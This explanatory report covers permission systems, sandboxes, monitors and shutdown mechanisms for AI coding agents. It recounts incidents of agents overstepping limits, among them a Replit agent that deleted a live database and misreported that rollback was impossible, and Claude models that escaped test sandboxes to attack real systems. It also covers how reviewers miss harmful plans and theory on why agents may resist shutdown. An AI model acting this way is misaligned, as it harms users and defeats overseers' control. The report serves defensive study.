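Anthropic, which sells the product, produced or paid for most of the favourable evidence. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticises vendors' own tests for covering a single agent on a closed set of cases. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

In Anthropic's favour, it published the 17 percent figure when it could have led with the 5.7 percent one. It also said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Apollo's attacks were also a real test, because Anthropic hadn't seen them and couldn't prepare for them.

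The independent studies are also slanted, because researchers looking for a weakness choose tasks that expose it, just as a company has reasons to choose tasks its product handles well. Together, the studies show that auto mode does well on plainly dangerous commands and badly when the danger depends on an unstated limit or a hidden effect. None of the independent studies measures how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, which would require access to real sessions and someone to judge them.

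### Shared blind spots

The agent and its reviewer usually come from the same company. If both were trained on similar data, they may judge the same actions to be reasonable. In March 2026, auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent could run on the same model.

Anthropic's 17 percent already includes some of this effect, because the company measured the rate on dangerous actions its own agents had attempted. The rate could still change whenever a new agent makes new kinds of mistakes.

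Choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't seem to be enough. Wu and colleagues paired an agent from one company with a reviewer from another, and most of the hidden-tool tasks still ended in harm. Yang and colleagues gave the same actions to nine models, which missed 29 to 87 percent of the forbidden ones on the original requests. The setting that best separated permitted from forbidden actions still missed 29 percent of the forbidden ones and blocked 30 percent of the permitted ones. Models from different companies still lack the same facts when they read the same incomplete record.

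An agent that hid its intentions would be harder still to catch. OpenAI states that Auto-review does not protect against such an agent, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's reasoning, so a false explanation can't affect its decision, but it would approve a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking actions. Anthropic relies on separate monitoring of the model's written reasoning to catch such plans.

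## Permissions, sandboxes and other enforced limits

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service that builds and hosts applications from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of a project run by the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the service. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had repeatedly told the agent about it. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data.

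The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit. Both changes take an ability away from the agent, so neither depends on how it interprets a request.

An instruction, like Lemkin's freeze, is text that the model reads and may or may not follow. An enforced limit is a check in the harness, the operating system or an outside service that blocks certain requests whatever the model outputs. Instructions are more flexible, because a model can apply "don't touch anything customers rely on" to a system that nobody thought to list. An enforced limit covers only what someone has specified, but it still holds when the model misreads an instruction or the harness drops one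 from a long session. The reviewer in auto mode falls in between, since it works outside the agent but is also a model interpreting rules.

### A rules file and a gate

Many teams put the rules they want coding agents to follow in a file at the top level of a project, where the agents read it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare such a file with an enforced limit. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on up to 20 small web applications with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of the same length, or no file. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts and scored their code with tests they couldn't see.

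Three of the agents also faced situations that gave them a reason to cross a boundary. In one, a service refused a request, but an older route marked "do not use" was available. A gate in front of the simulated service blocked and logged forbidden requests. The gate was an ordinary filter that didn't use a model.

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the rules file. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. In another 45 runs, with the neutral file and no gate, seven forbidden requests reached the service, which refused three.

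The rules file also caused a problem, because two of its rules conflicted on these tasks. One required agents to label requests so that a service could recognise repeats, and the other required them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task and scored about the same as before. Codex added the labels, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Dhuri's tests were based on what the task asked, so the drop is better evidence of a badly written file than of a careless agent.

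The study could not settle its main question. An error in Dhuri's script left the gate in place at these boundaries in both the no-file and the rules-file runs, so nobody knows how often agents with the rules file would have crossed an ungated one. The sample was also far too small, since reliably detecting a drop from 7 percent to 3.5 percent would take roughly 670 runs in each group. In all five runs without a file, OpenCode used an access token it had found, but that token reached the service in none of the five runs with the rules file, which hints that the file helps. The study confirms that a gate stops the requests it is set up to stop, but it shows little about how well agents obey a rules file.

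### Allow, ask and deny

The most familiar enforced limit is a set of allow, ask and deny rules in the harness. Suppose a shop wants an agent to answer questions about its orders. The agent may read the database but must never delete anything from it. A short policy could look like this:

- **Allow:** read the orders and products tables.
- **Ask:** read the customers table.
- **Deny:** everything else.
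- **Database account:** may read these three tables, but may not change data or run stored routines.

The harness applies the first three lines and the database applies the fourth. A stored routine is a small program kept inside the database. The table shows what happens to three requests under the policy.

| Request | Harness | Database | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count last week's late orders | Allows it | Allows it | Runs |
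| Delete duplicate orders | Denies it | Would refuse, since the account can't delete | Blocked |
| Read the orders through a routine that also deletes old ones | May allow it, because it looks like a read | Refuses, since the account can't run routines | Blocked |

The fourth line is needed because of the third request. The database checks the account's permissions, regardless of how the command is worded. The administrator has to set these permissions deliberately. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, any account can by default run a newly created routine, and some routines run with their creator's permissions.

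"Deny everything else" is also safer than a list of forbidden commands, because it blocks the ones the author forgot to list. But it blocks more legitimate work, and Zhong and colleagues found that users switch off overly strict policies.

Like other checks on single requests, this policy can miss a harmful sequence of requests. If another rule lets the shop's agent send messages, the agent can copy the orders into an email without breaking either rule.

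### Access tokens limited by task and time

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. With outside services, this mostly depends on the access token, which can be limited to certain resources, operations and periods of time.

For the PocketOS staging job, a suitable token might have allowed the agent only to read and change settings in the staging environment, and expired after an hour. Expiry makes old tokens useless, including any that an agent finds left over from another job. But unlike the restriction to staging, it doesn't limit the damage from a mistake made while the token is valid.

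A valid token doesn't show whether the right program is using it, or for what purpose, so where tokens are stored also matters. Dhuri's harness accidentally left four companies' access keys within reach of every agent. One run printed all four, though no agent used a key belonging to another company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to keep such keys out of the agent's environment. Separate software can add the key to each permitted outgoing request, so the agent can use the service without holding the key.

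It can be hard to know in advance which permissions a task needs. MiniScope, a research system covered in Michael and Roesner's survey, treats this as an optimisation problem and computes the smallest set of permissions required. That works best when the steps are predictable. An agent repairing a login page may discover only halfway through that it needs a particular log, and someone then has to approve each extra permission.

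### Sandboxes

A sandbox's limits apply to everything the agent runs inside it. This closes the gap that Zhong and colleagues found most often, where rules for the harness's own file tools didn't cover operating-system commands. If the sandbox makes a folder read-only, neither a file tool nor a command can delete its contents.

Sandboxes need to limit access to both files and the network. An agent that can read only one project but has an open network connection can still send that project to a stranger, and an agent with no connection but access to the whole disk can still erase it.

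Some sandboxes isolate programs more strongly than others. A container shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that core may let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own copy of the operating system and is usually harder to escape. In August 2026 Anthropic reported moving its high-risk cybersecurity exercises to stronger isolation and having unreleased models look for weaknesses in it.

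A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. If it contains the only copy of a project, the agent can delete the project. It also doesn't stop the agent from sending data to a permitted website that shouldn't receive it. A restriction on one tool is easy to mistake for a restriction on the whole environment. For example, the unintended actions Anthropic disclosed in October included cases in which Claude got around the limits of its web-reading tool.

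### Spending and rate caps

A cap limits how much an agent can do without judging whether any of it is sensible. The most that a spending cap lets an agent lose is

cap per period × number of periods before someone notices

An agent with a spending cap of $200 a day could waste about $6,000 between monthly checks of the accounts. Weekly checks would reduce that to $1,400 without lowering the cap.

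Rate caps work well against mistakes that consist of many small steps. The Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would have deleted fewer than 20 in that time under a cap of ten a minute, and somebody might have noticed. But a rate cap would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request. Such cases require a cap on the size of each action. The $5 million transfer in *AgentAbstain* failed only because the account's balance happened to act as such a cap.

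A spending limit also has to cover everything the agent starts. If an agent divides its work among ten subagents, and each has its own $200 allowance, together they can spend $2,000. Permission researchers have paid little attention to this kind of harm. Michael and Roesner list the misuse of a user's money and computing allowance among the threats that future systems should consider.

### Agents falsely accused of errors

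These limits apply whatever the agent's reason for acting. The gate in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, the September 2026 experiment on false accusations, does prompt the agent for a reason. In one of the 365 tasks, a manager wrongly blames a fault on a website's certificate, the file that lets browsers connect to it securely. The agent finds that it has no replacement and recognises that removing the certificate setting will break secure connections. It removes the setting anyway, and the site goes down.

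The facts that would disprove the accusation are always stored where the agent can't look, such as in another company's system. The project does contain records that support the existing work, so the agent should leave that work alone and ask for more information. Of the 14 models run in Claude Code, the worst damaged correct work in 60 percent of runs. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding the records that supported it.

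The researchers compared three remedies. The gate, which required evidence or a second confirmation, cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9 to 11.9 percent. The written rule would cut it to roughly 14 percent. A gate triggered by warning signals during the run cut harm, measured by how many later operations failed, by 74 percent. Because this is a different measure, it doesn't show that this gate was better than the first. The benchmark supplied the warning signals, so a company would have to build its own way of detecting them.

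The gap between the written rule and the gate may be small because the gate enforces only part of the decision. It can require the agent to cite something, but the agent still chooses what to cite and how to interpret it. These agents had also made an error of judgement, which a reminder can correct.

Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so a gate that blocked all changes would get a perfect score. In real work the user is often right, and the scores don't measure how often the gate would delay a necessary repair.

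### Research systems and commercial agents

Researchers have proposed many ways to enforce a user's permissions, but few of them have reached the products people use. In their July 2026 survey, Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They looked for three qualities in the proposals:

| Quality | Research systems |
|---|---|
| Little work for the user | 12 of 21 |
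| Rules with a precise formal meaning | 11 of 21 |
| Enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement | 12 of 21 |
| All three | 0 of 21 |

The third row includes systems that ask the user to decide. None of the 21 systems came with a mathematical proof that its enforcement software works correctly, although that software is a good candidate for one because it is small compared with the rest of an agent.

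The commercial agents mostly lacked these qualities, and their settings could be misleading. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers chose "Needs approval" for an email tool, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the request as not needing approval. A draft does little harm, but the user could stop Claude from creating drafts without approval only by removing the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking permission, although the ordinary chat mode needed permission to do so.

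Most of the products let users change permissions later, but only six of the research systems clearly did. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception among the products. Once a session had access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. They tested the products in May and June 2026, and some details may have changed since.

### Exercises that reached real systems

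On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own tests, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

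In the tests, a model tried to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had left the sandbox connected. Out of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one case Claude published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

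"You have no internet access" was a false claim about the environment, not a rule Claude was told to follow or an enforced limit. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, so the incidents are poor evidence of what it would have done if told to stay off the internet. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with changes. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to dissuade, and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic now tells testers to state what is in scope and to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

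The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a related problem with a connection it had deliberately left open. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic's review covered several models and many different exercises.

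Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident there, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan flagged and found no other incident of similar severity. A gate like Dhuri's logs each refusal, but a sandbox with an open connection has no refusals to log, so somebody has to test it before the run or read the records afterwards.

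### The repairs

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations and added more layers. The main new one is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to escape the sandbox and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

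Testers must also verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before starting a series of runs, they must have the model itself try to get out of the sandbox under close supervision. They must also check that each exercise has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents to test its monitors. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's reviewer would have stopped two of the three. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer to avoid this problem.

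The replay is a favourable test because Anthropic built the new classifier after it knew about these incidents. The classifier can also stop only the escape attempts it recognises, whereas a properly closed connection doesn't need to recognise them. Anthropic believes that isolation as originally intended would have prevented all four incidents.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's other evaluations still used the live web. On 18 July 2026, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

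The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they found the tip in the website's records as spam, and that it had never reached an investigator. The police still criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

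The only safeguard that worked was the website's spam filter. Anthropic's harness could have let the model read pages and fill in forms but blocked it from submitting them. A rate cap would not have helped, because only one form was involved. The classifier for sandbox escapes might not have reacted either, because this model was supposed to have internet access.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. This is the most drastic of the fixes and probably the most dependable, but it makes tests less realistic, as Anthropic had already acknowledged in July. An agent tested only on copies of websites may behave differently when a customer connects it to the real ones.

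## What it takes to be able to shut an agent down

If an agent gets past its limits, its operators have to stop it while it is running. Shutdown capability is their technical ability to stop the agent and everything it has started. It requires a stop mechanism, the software and hardware that end a run, and some laws now call for one. Shutdown capability is separate from whether the model resists shutdown and whether it is corrigible, meaning that it supports its operators' efforts to correct it.

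*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off. Such an agent does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs or reports broken safety measures. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut down both it and any agents it creates.

A stop mechanism can work on an uncooperative model. For example, if an agent rewrites its own shutdown script whenever it can but runs on a rented virtual machine, the operator can still stop it by deleting the machine from another computer.

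An agent can also pose no risk of resisting shutdown and still not be corrigible. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no information about its off switch and cannot interfere with it. But MuZero also would not report a broken switch, as a corrigible agent would.

A corrigible agent can lack a stop mechanism. It may accept every correction, but an order to stop will arrive too late if its harness delivers new messages only after the current task ends. Corrigibility normally includes non-resistance, but an agent disposed to accept correction can still ignore a genuine order, for instance if it mistakes the order for a prompt injection.

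### What has to stop

Ending the agent's main process is easier than stopping everything else that can go on using its authority. Zhu and Wang (2026) list many such things in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, and the table groups the main ones.

| What may still be active | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | A command that is still running | Ending the process from outside the harness |
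| Agents it started | A subagent editing files on another server | A record of every agent started, and a stop order to each |
| Scheduled jobs | A nightly clean-up that the agent set up | Removing the job from the scheduler |
| Queued actions | A payment request waiting at another company | Cancelling the request, or having the company refuse it |
| Live credentials | An access token saved in a script | Revoking the token and any others made from it |

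A copy of the model on another machine would survive all of these steps.

Zhu and Wang describe a shutdown that appears to succeed but doesn't stop what the agent started. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another worker picks it up and completes the reservation.

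Shutting down that worker as well could interrupt its jobs for somebody else. In Zhu and Wang's design, the operator instead retires only the authority the agent was using. Each outside service then refuses new actions that depend on that authority, and the system accounts for every message in transit. The system reports that the authority is dead, that something is still live, or that the status is unknown, and it never counts a lack of response as success. The design passed all 17 of its scripted tests. Its weakness is that every service involved must cooperate. If a service provides no way to check or block late actions, the system can only report that the status is unknown.

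### Tests of the stop controls in six frameworks

An agent framework is ready-made software for building a harness, and many developers rely on its stop controls. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests ran small scripted programs without a model, so every failure came from the framework.

| What an operator would expect | What went wrong | Frameworks that failed |
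|---|---|---|
| Nothing more happens after a cancellation | An action finished after the framework had confirmed the cancellation | 6 of 6 |
| Nothing more happens after a time limit | An action finished after the framework had reported a time-out | 3 of 6 |
| Nothing else happens while a run waits for approval | Another action from the same step went ahead | 5 of 5 |
| No action runs twice when a run resumes | An action from before the pause ran again | 2 of 5 |

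Some frameworks have no built-in time limit, so Khan used the programming language's own. CrewAI has no approval step before an action, so the last two rows cover only five frameworks.

If an agent acts after being cancelled, it is usually only finishing the action already in progress, but that action could be a payment. Whether cancellation worked often depended on how a developer had written the tool, and an operator cancelling the agent has no way of knowing how it was written.

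In tests with real models, an action went through during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written those tasks to create that situation. On a more natural customer-service benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not occur.

Khan's fix is to make every action pass through a gate outside the framework. After a cancellation, the gate blocks the run's remaining actions. It stopped every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it cannot stop actions that reach the outside world by another route.

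### Who can give the order

An agent can also obey a stop order from the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop order therefore needs proof of who sent it, such as a digital signature. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests agents by inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs, gives the agent a way to check that a request is valid.

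*The Law of Stop* also argues that a stop must rest on controls outside the agent's reach. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) studies a kind of switch that does not meet this condition. A defender places a signal in a web page or a tool's output to make the agent stop. This could be useful against a criminal's agent, because the defender needs no access to the harness. But it works only if the model responds to the signal, which reaches the model the same way a prompt injection does.

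### Stopping halfway through a job

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is migrating a shop's customer addresses from an old database table to a new one. It creates the new table, copies a million addresses in batches, switches the shop's systems to the new table and deletes the old one.

If the operator stops the agent during the copying, the shop keeps using the old table and nothing is lost. But if the operator stops it after it has switched the website to the new table and before it has switched the delivery system, customers' address changes go into the new table while courier labels still come from the old one. Parcels for customers who have changed their address then go to the wrong homes until someone notices.

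A safe stopping point is a moment when the data is consistent and another person or program could finish the job or reverse it. The shop can make the migration safer to stop by switching all its systems in a single step, keeping the old table for a few weeks, and recording progress outside the agent's memory.

The operator also needs both a gentle stop, which lets the current batch finish, and a hard stop, which ends everything immediately. If a batch never takes more than five seconds, the harness could begin with a gentle stop and follow it with a hard one ten seconds later. An operator who sees the agent doing harm should go straight to the hard stop. If each batch is a database transaction, the database will discard any batch that the hard stop interrupts.

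Soares and colleagues illustrated the same difficulty with an agent constructing a building. Halting its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but having it dismantle what it had built could keep parts of the agent active for days. Where possible, people or ordinary software should handle the cleanup, because an agent that needs stopping is a poor choice to manage its own shutdown.

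### Permissions that lapse

A stop order has to reach either the agent or the systems it uses, and a broken connection can prevent that. A permission that expires unless the operator's control system renews it avoids this problem. For example, an access token could last 60 seconds, and the control system could renew it every 20 seconds. If the operator stops the renewals or the control system crashes, the agent loses access within a minute. The agent must not be able to renew the token itself.

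Shorter terms leave a runaway agent less time to act, but they also make it easier to interrupt jobs that are working properly. A one-minute network fault would cut off the address migration, so the job needs safe stopping points throughout.

Zhu and Wang point out that an expired permission stops an action only if the service checks the permission when the action is carried out. A payment that a company has already accepted may still go through, and a scheduled job with its own credential will keep running.

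Long jobs can also send a heartbeat, a regular signal to the system that controls them. Khan tested this in Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A job that sent heartbeats received notice of its cancellation and took no further action, while the same job without heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation.

### How fast a stop would have to be

Few figures have been published for how quickly operators can halt a running agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry design, which monitors agents from separate hardware, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and isolating the agent does not stop a job it has already left with another company. NVIDIA's OpenShell software issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones whenever it restarts a sandbox.

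When a person has to press the button, the delay has three parts:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

Faster hardware shortens only the last of these. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and was over long before Crane could alert Railway. Once Railway had accepted the request, even stopping the agent instantly would not have helped, because halting an agent does not cancel work already under way on another company's system. Only a check before the request or a delay on Railway's side could have saved the volume.

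Stopping an agent helps more when damage builds up gradually. If the agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds worked at a steady pace, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70 percent of them.

### Why a goal can give an agent a reason to resist

All these mechanisms are less reliable if the agent works against them. Theoretical work, much of it older than today's agents, examines when an agent would do this. The basic argument is that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In this work, saying that an agent wants or believes something means only that it acts as if it did.

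Soares and colleagues asked whether designers could remove the incentive by choosing the right utility function, the numerical score that an agent tries to maximise. The function should meet five requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job.

Suppose the agent scores 10 points for finishing the job, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The agent loses 1 point if it disables the button, but it can press the button itself without losing any. The table gives its expected score for each choice.

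| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The agent disables the button if shutting down scores too little and presses it if shutting down scores too much. It gains nothing by interfering only if the two outcomes are worth the same. Because the value of continuing changes as the agent works, Soares and colleagues examined a correction, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, that keeps them equal. After a press, the agent receives

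U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Here U_N is the score for the normal job, U_S is the score for shutting down properly, and E is the expected value given what the agent has done so far.

This method, utility indifference, gives the agent no reason to sacrifice anything for control of the button. But the agent also won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the agents it builds obey the button. If a disobedient subagent lowers the expected shutdown score, the correction rises by the same amount, which offsets the loss.

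The correction can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from watching the coin is 5. The agent could build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which raises the expected score "if not pressed" to 10. Because the correction gives the agent that amount after tails too, building the device raises its expected score from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

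Soares and colleagues found no function that met all five requirements. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that got control of its own off switch would press it. Such an agent would not resist shutdown, but it might not be corrigible. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent with a strong enough reason to be off, but no access to the switch, might do harm to make people press it.

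### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is, rather than pursuing a fixed goal. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0. A perfect judge allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that does not ask gets the better of acting and switching off, which is max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

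E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the judge makes the wrong decision at rate e, deferring yields

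0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. So in this example, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. If it were 95 percent sure that the action was good, the person's error rate would have to be below 5 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch.

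Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands. If they also allowed every good action, an agent that deferred to them in this example would get 6 − 0.4 × 0.86 × 10, or about 2.6. That is only slightly better than acting alone, and even a modest penalty for the interruption would cancel the gain.

The main objection is that the robot defers only as long as it remains uncertain. In the model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Such an agent would be uncertain enough to study which drugs worked best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

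Designers could make a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful. The game also assumes that they have made the robot pursue the person's real interests, which is a large part of the original problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, but kept that assumption.

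### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid being shut down without reasoning about shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time spent going out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

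In Orseau and Armstrong's approach, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action, for example with a rule to stop all movement. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values, Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the value towards a target:

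- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it, so a forced stop does not lower the estimated value of the outdoor work. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so a forced stop can lower that value. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safely interruptible by making it use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

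The proof for these methods holds only in the long run, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions therefore cannot happen every time, although their probability can rise towards 1. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility.

An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted does not prepare to be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong note that a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. every night may need a completely different solution, because the agent should bring its work to a safe stopping point beforehand.

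### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asked which general features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with a shutdown button. His theorems cover more agents than those of Soares and colleagues do, because the agent only has to act as if it had preferences between trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. It does not need a utility function.

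According to the first theorem, if six conditions hold, an agent that prefers its prospects with the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers its prospects with the button pressed will try to cause it.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | A preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
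| Better Chances | An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good lotteries makes no difference |
| Backward Induction | The agent plans at least one step ahead by predicting its own next choice |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent has no objection to interfering with the button as such |

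The second theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent to have no preference about the button. It adds Completeness, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, because each short run can be exactly as good as only one long run. In at least 30 pairs, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to control the button.

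The third theorem says that a patient agent, one that will give up something now for a larger gain later, will in some cases also give up something now to control the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This is a problem because useful agents need patience for long tasks.

Together, the theorems imply that designers can be sure an agent will not interfere with the shutdown button only if the agent violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposes giving up Completeness.

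### No preference between runs of different lengths

Under Thornley's proposal, an agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that considered a short run with three facts exactly as good as a long run with three would prefer a long run with four. Thornley's agent would still have no preference between the short run with three and the long run with four, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run just because it might find more facts.

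Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on agents trained by trial and error, as Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes. The agents moved around small simulated grids and collected coins, and they could press a button to get more time. A special reward encouraged them to vary the length of their runs. The researchers used two measures, in which P(l) is the probability that a run has length l:

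Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l / the most the agent could expect at that length)

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices performance. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. An agent that always takes the long run collects ten coins, while a neutral agent collects 5.5 on average. The loss grows as the long run offers more coins. Both agents can still get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure only compares runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss should be smaller where operators decide how long a run lasts, since the agent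 then doesn't choose the length. A coin-collecting test also cannot show whether a language model would keep such preferences during real work.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that someone has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when asked. It could do so because it treats the request as evidence that continuing would do harm, or because it cares about following people's wishes. In the second case, it would break the condition about button manipulation.

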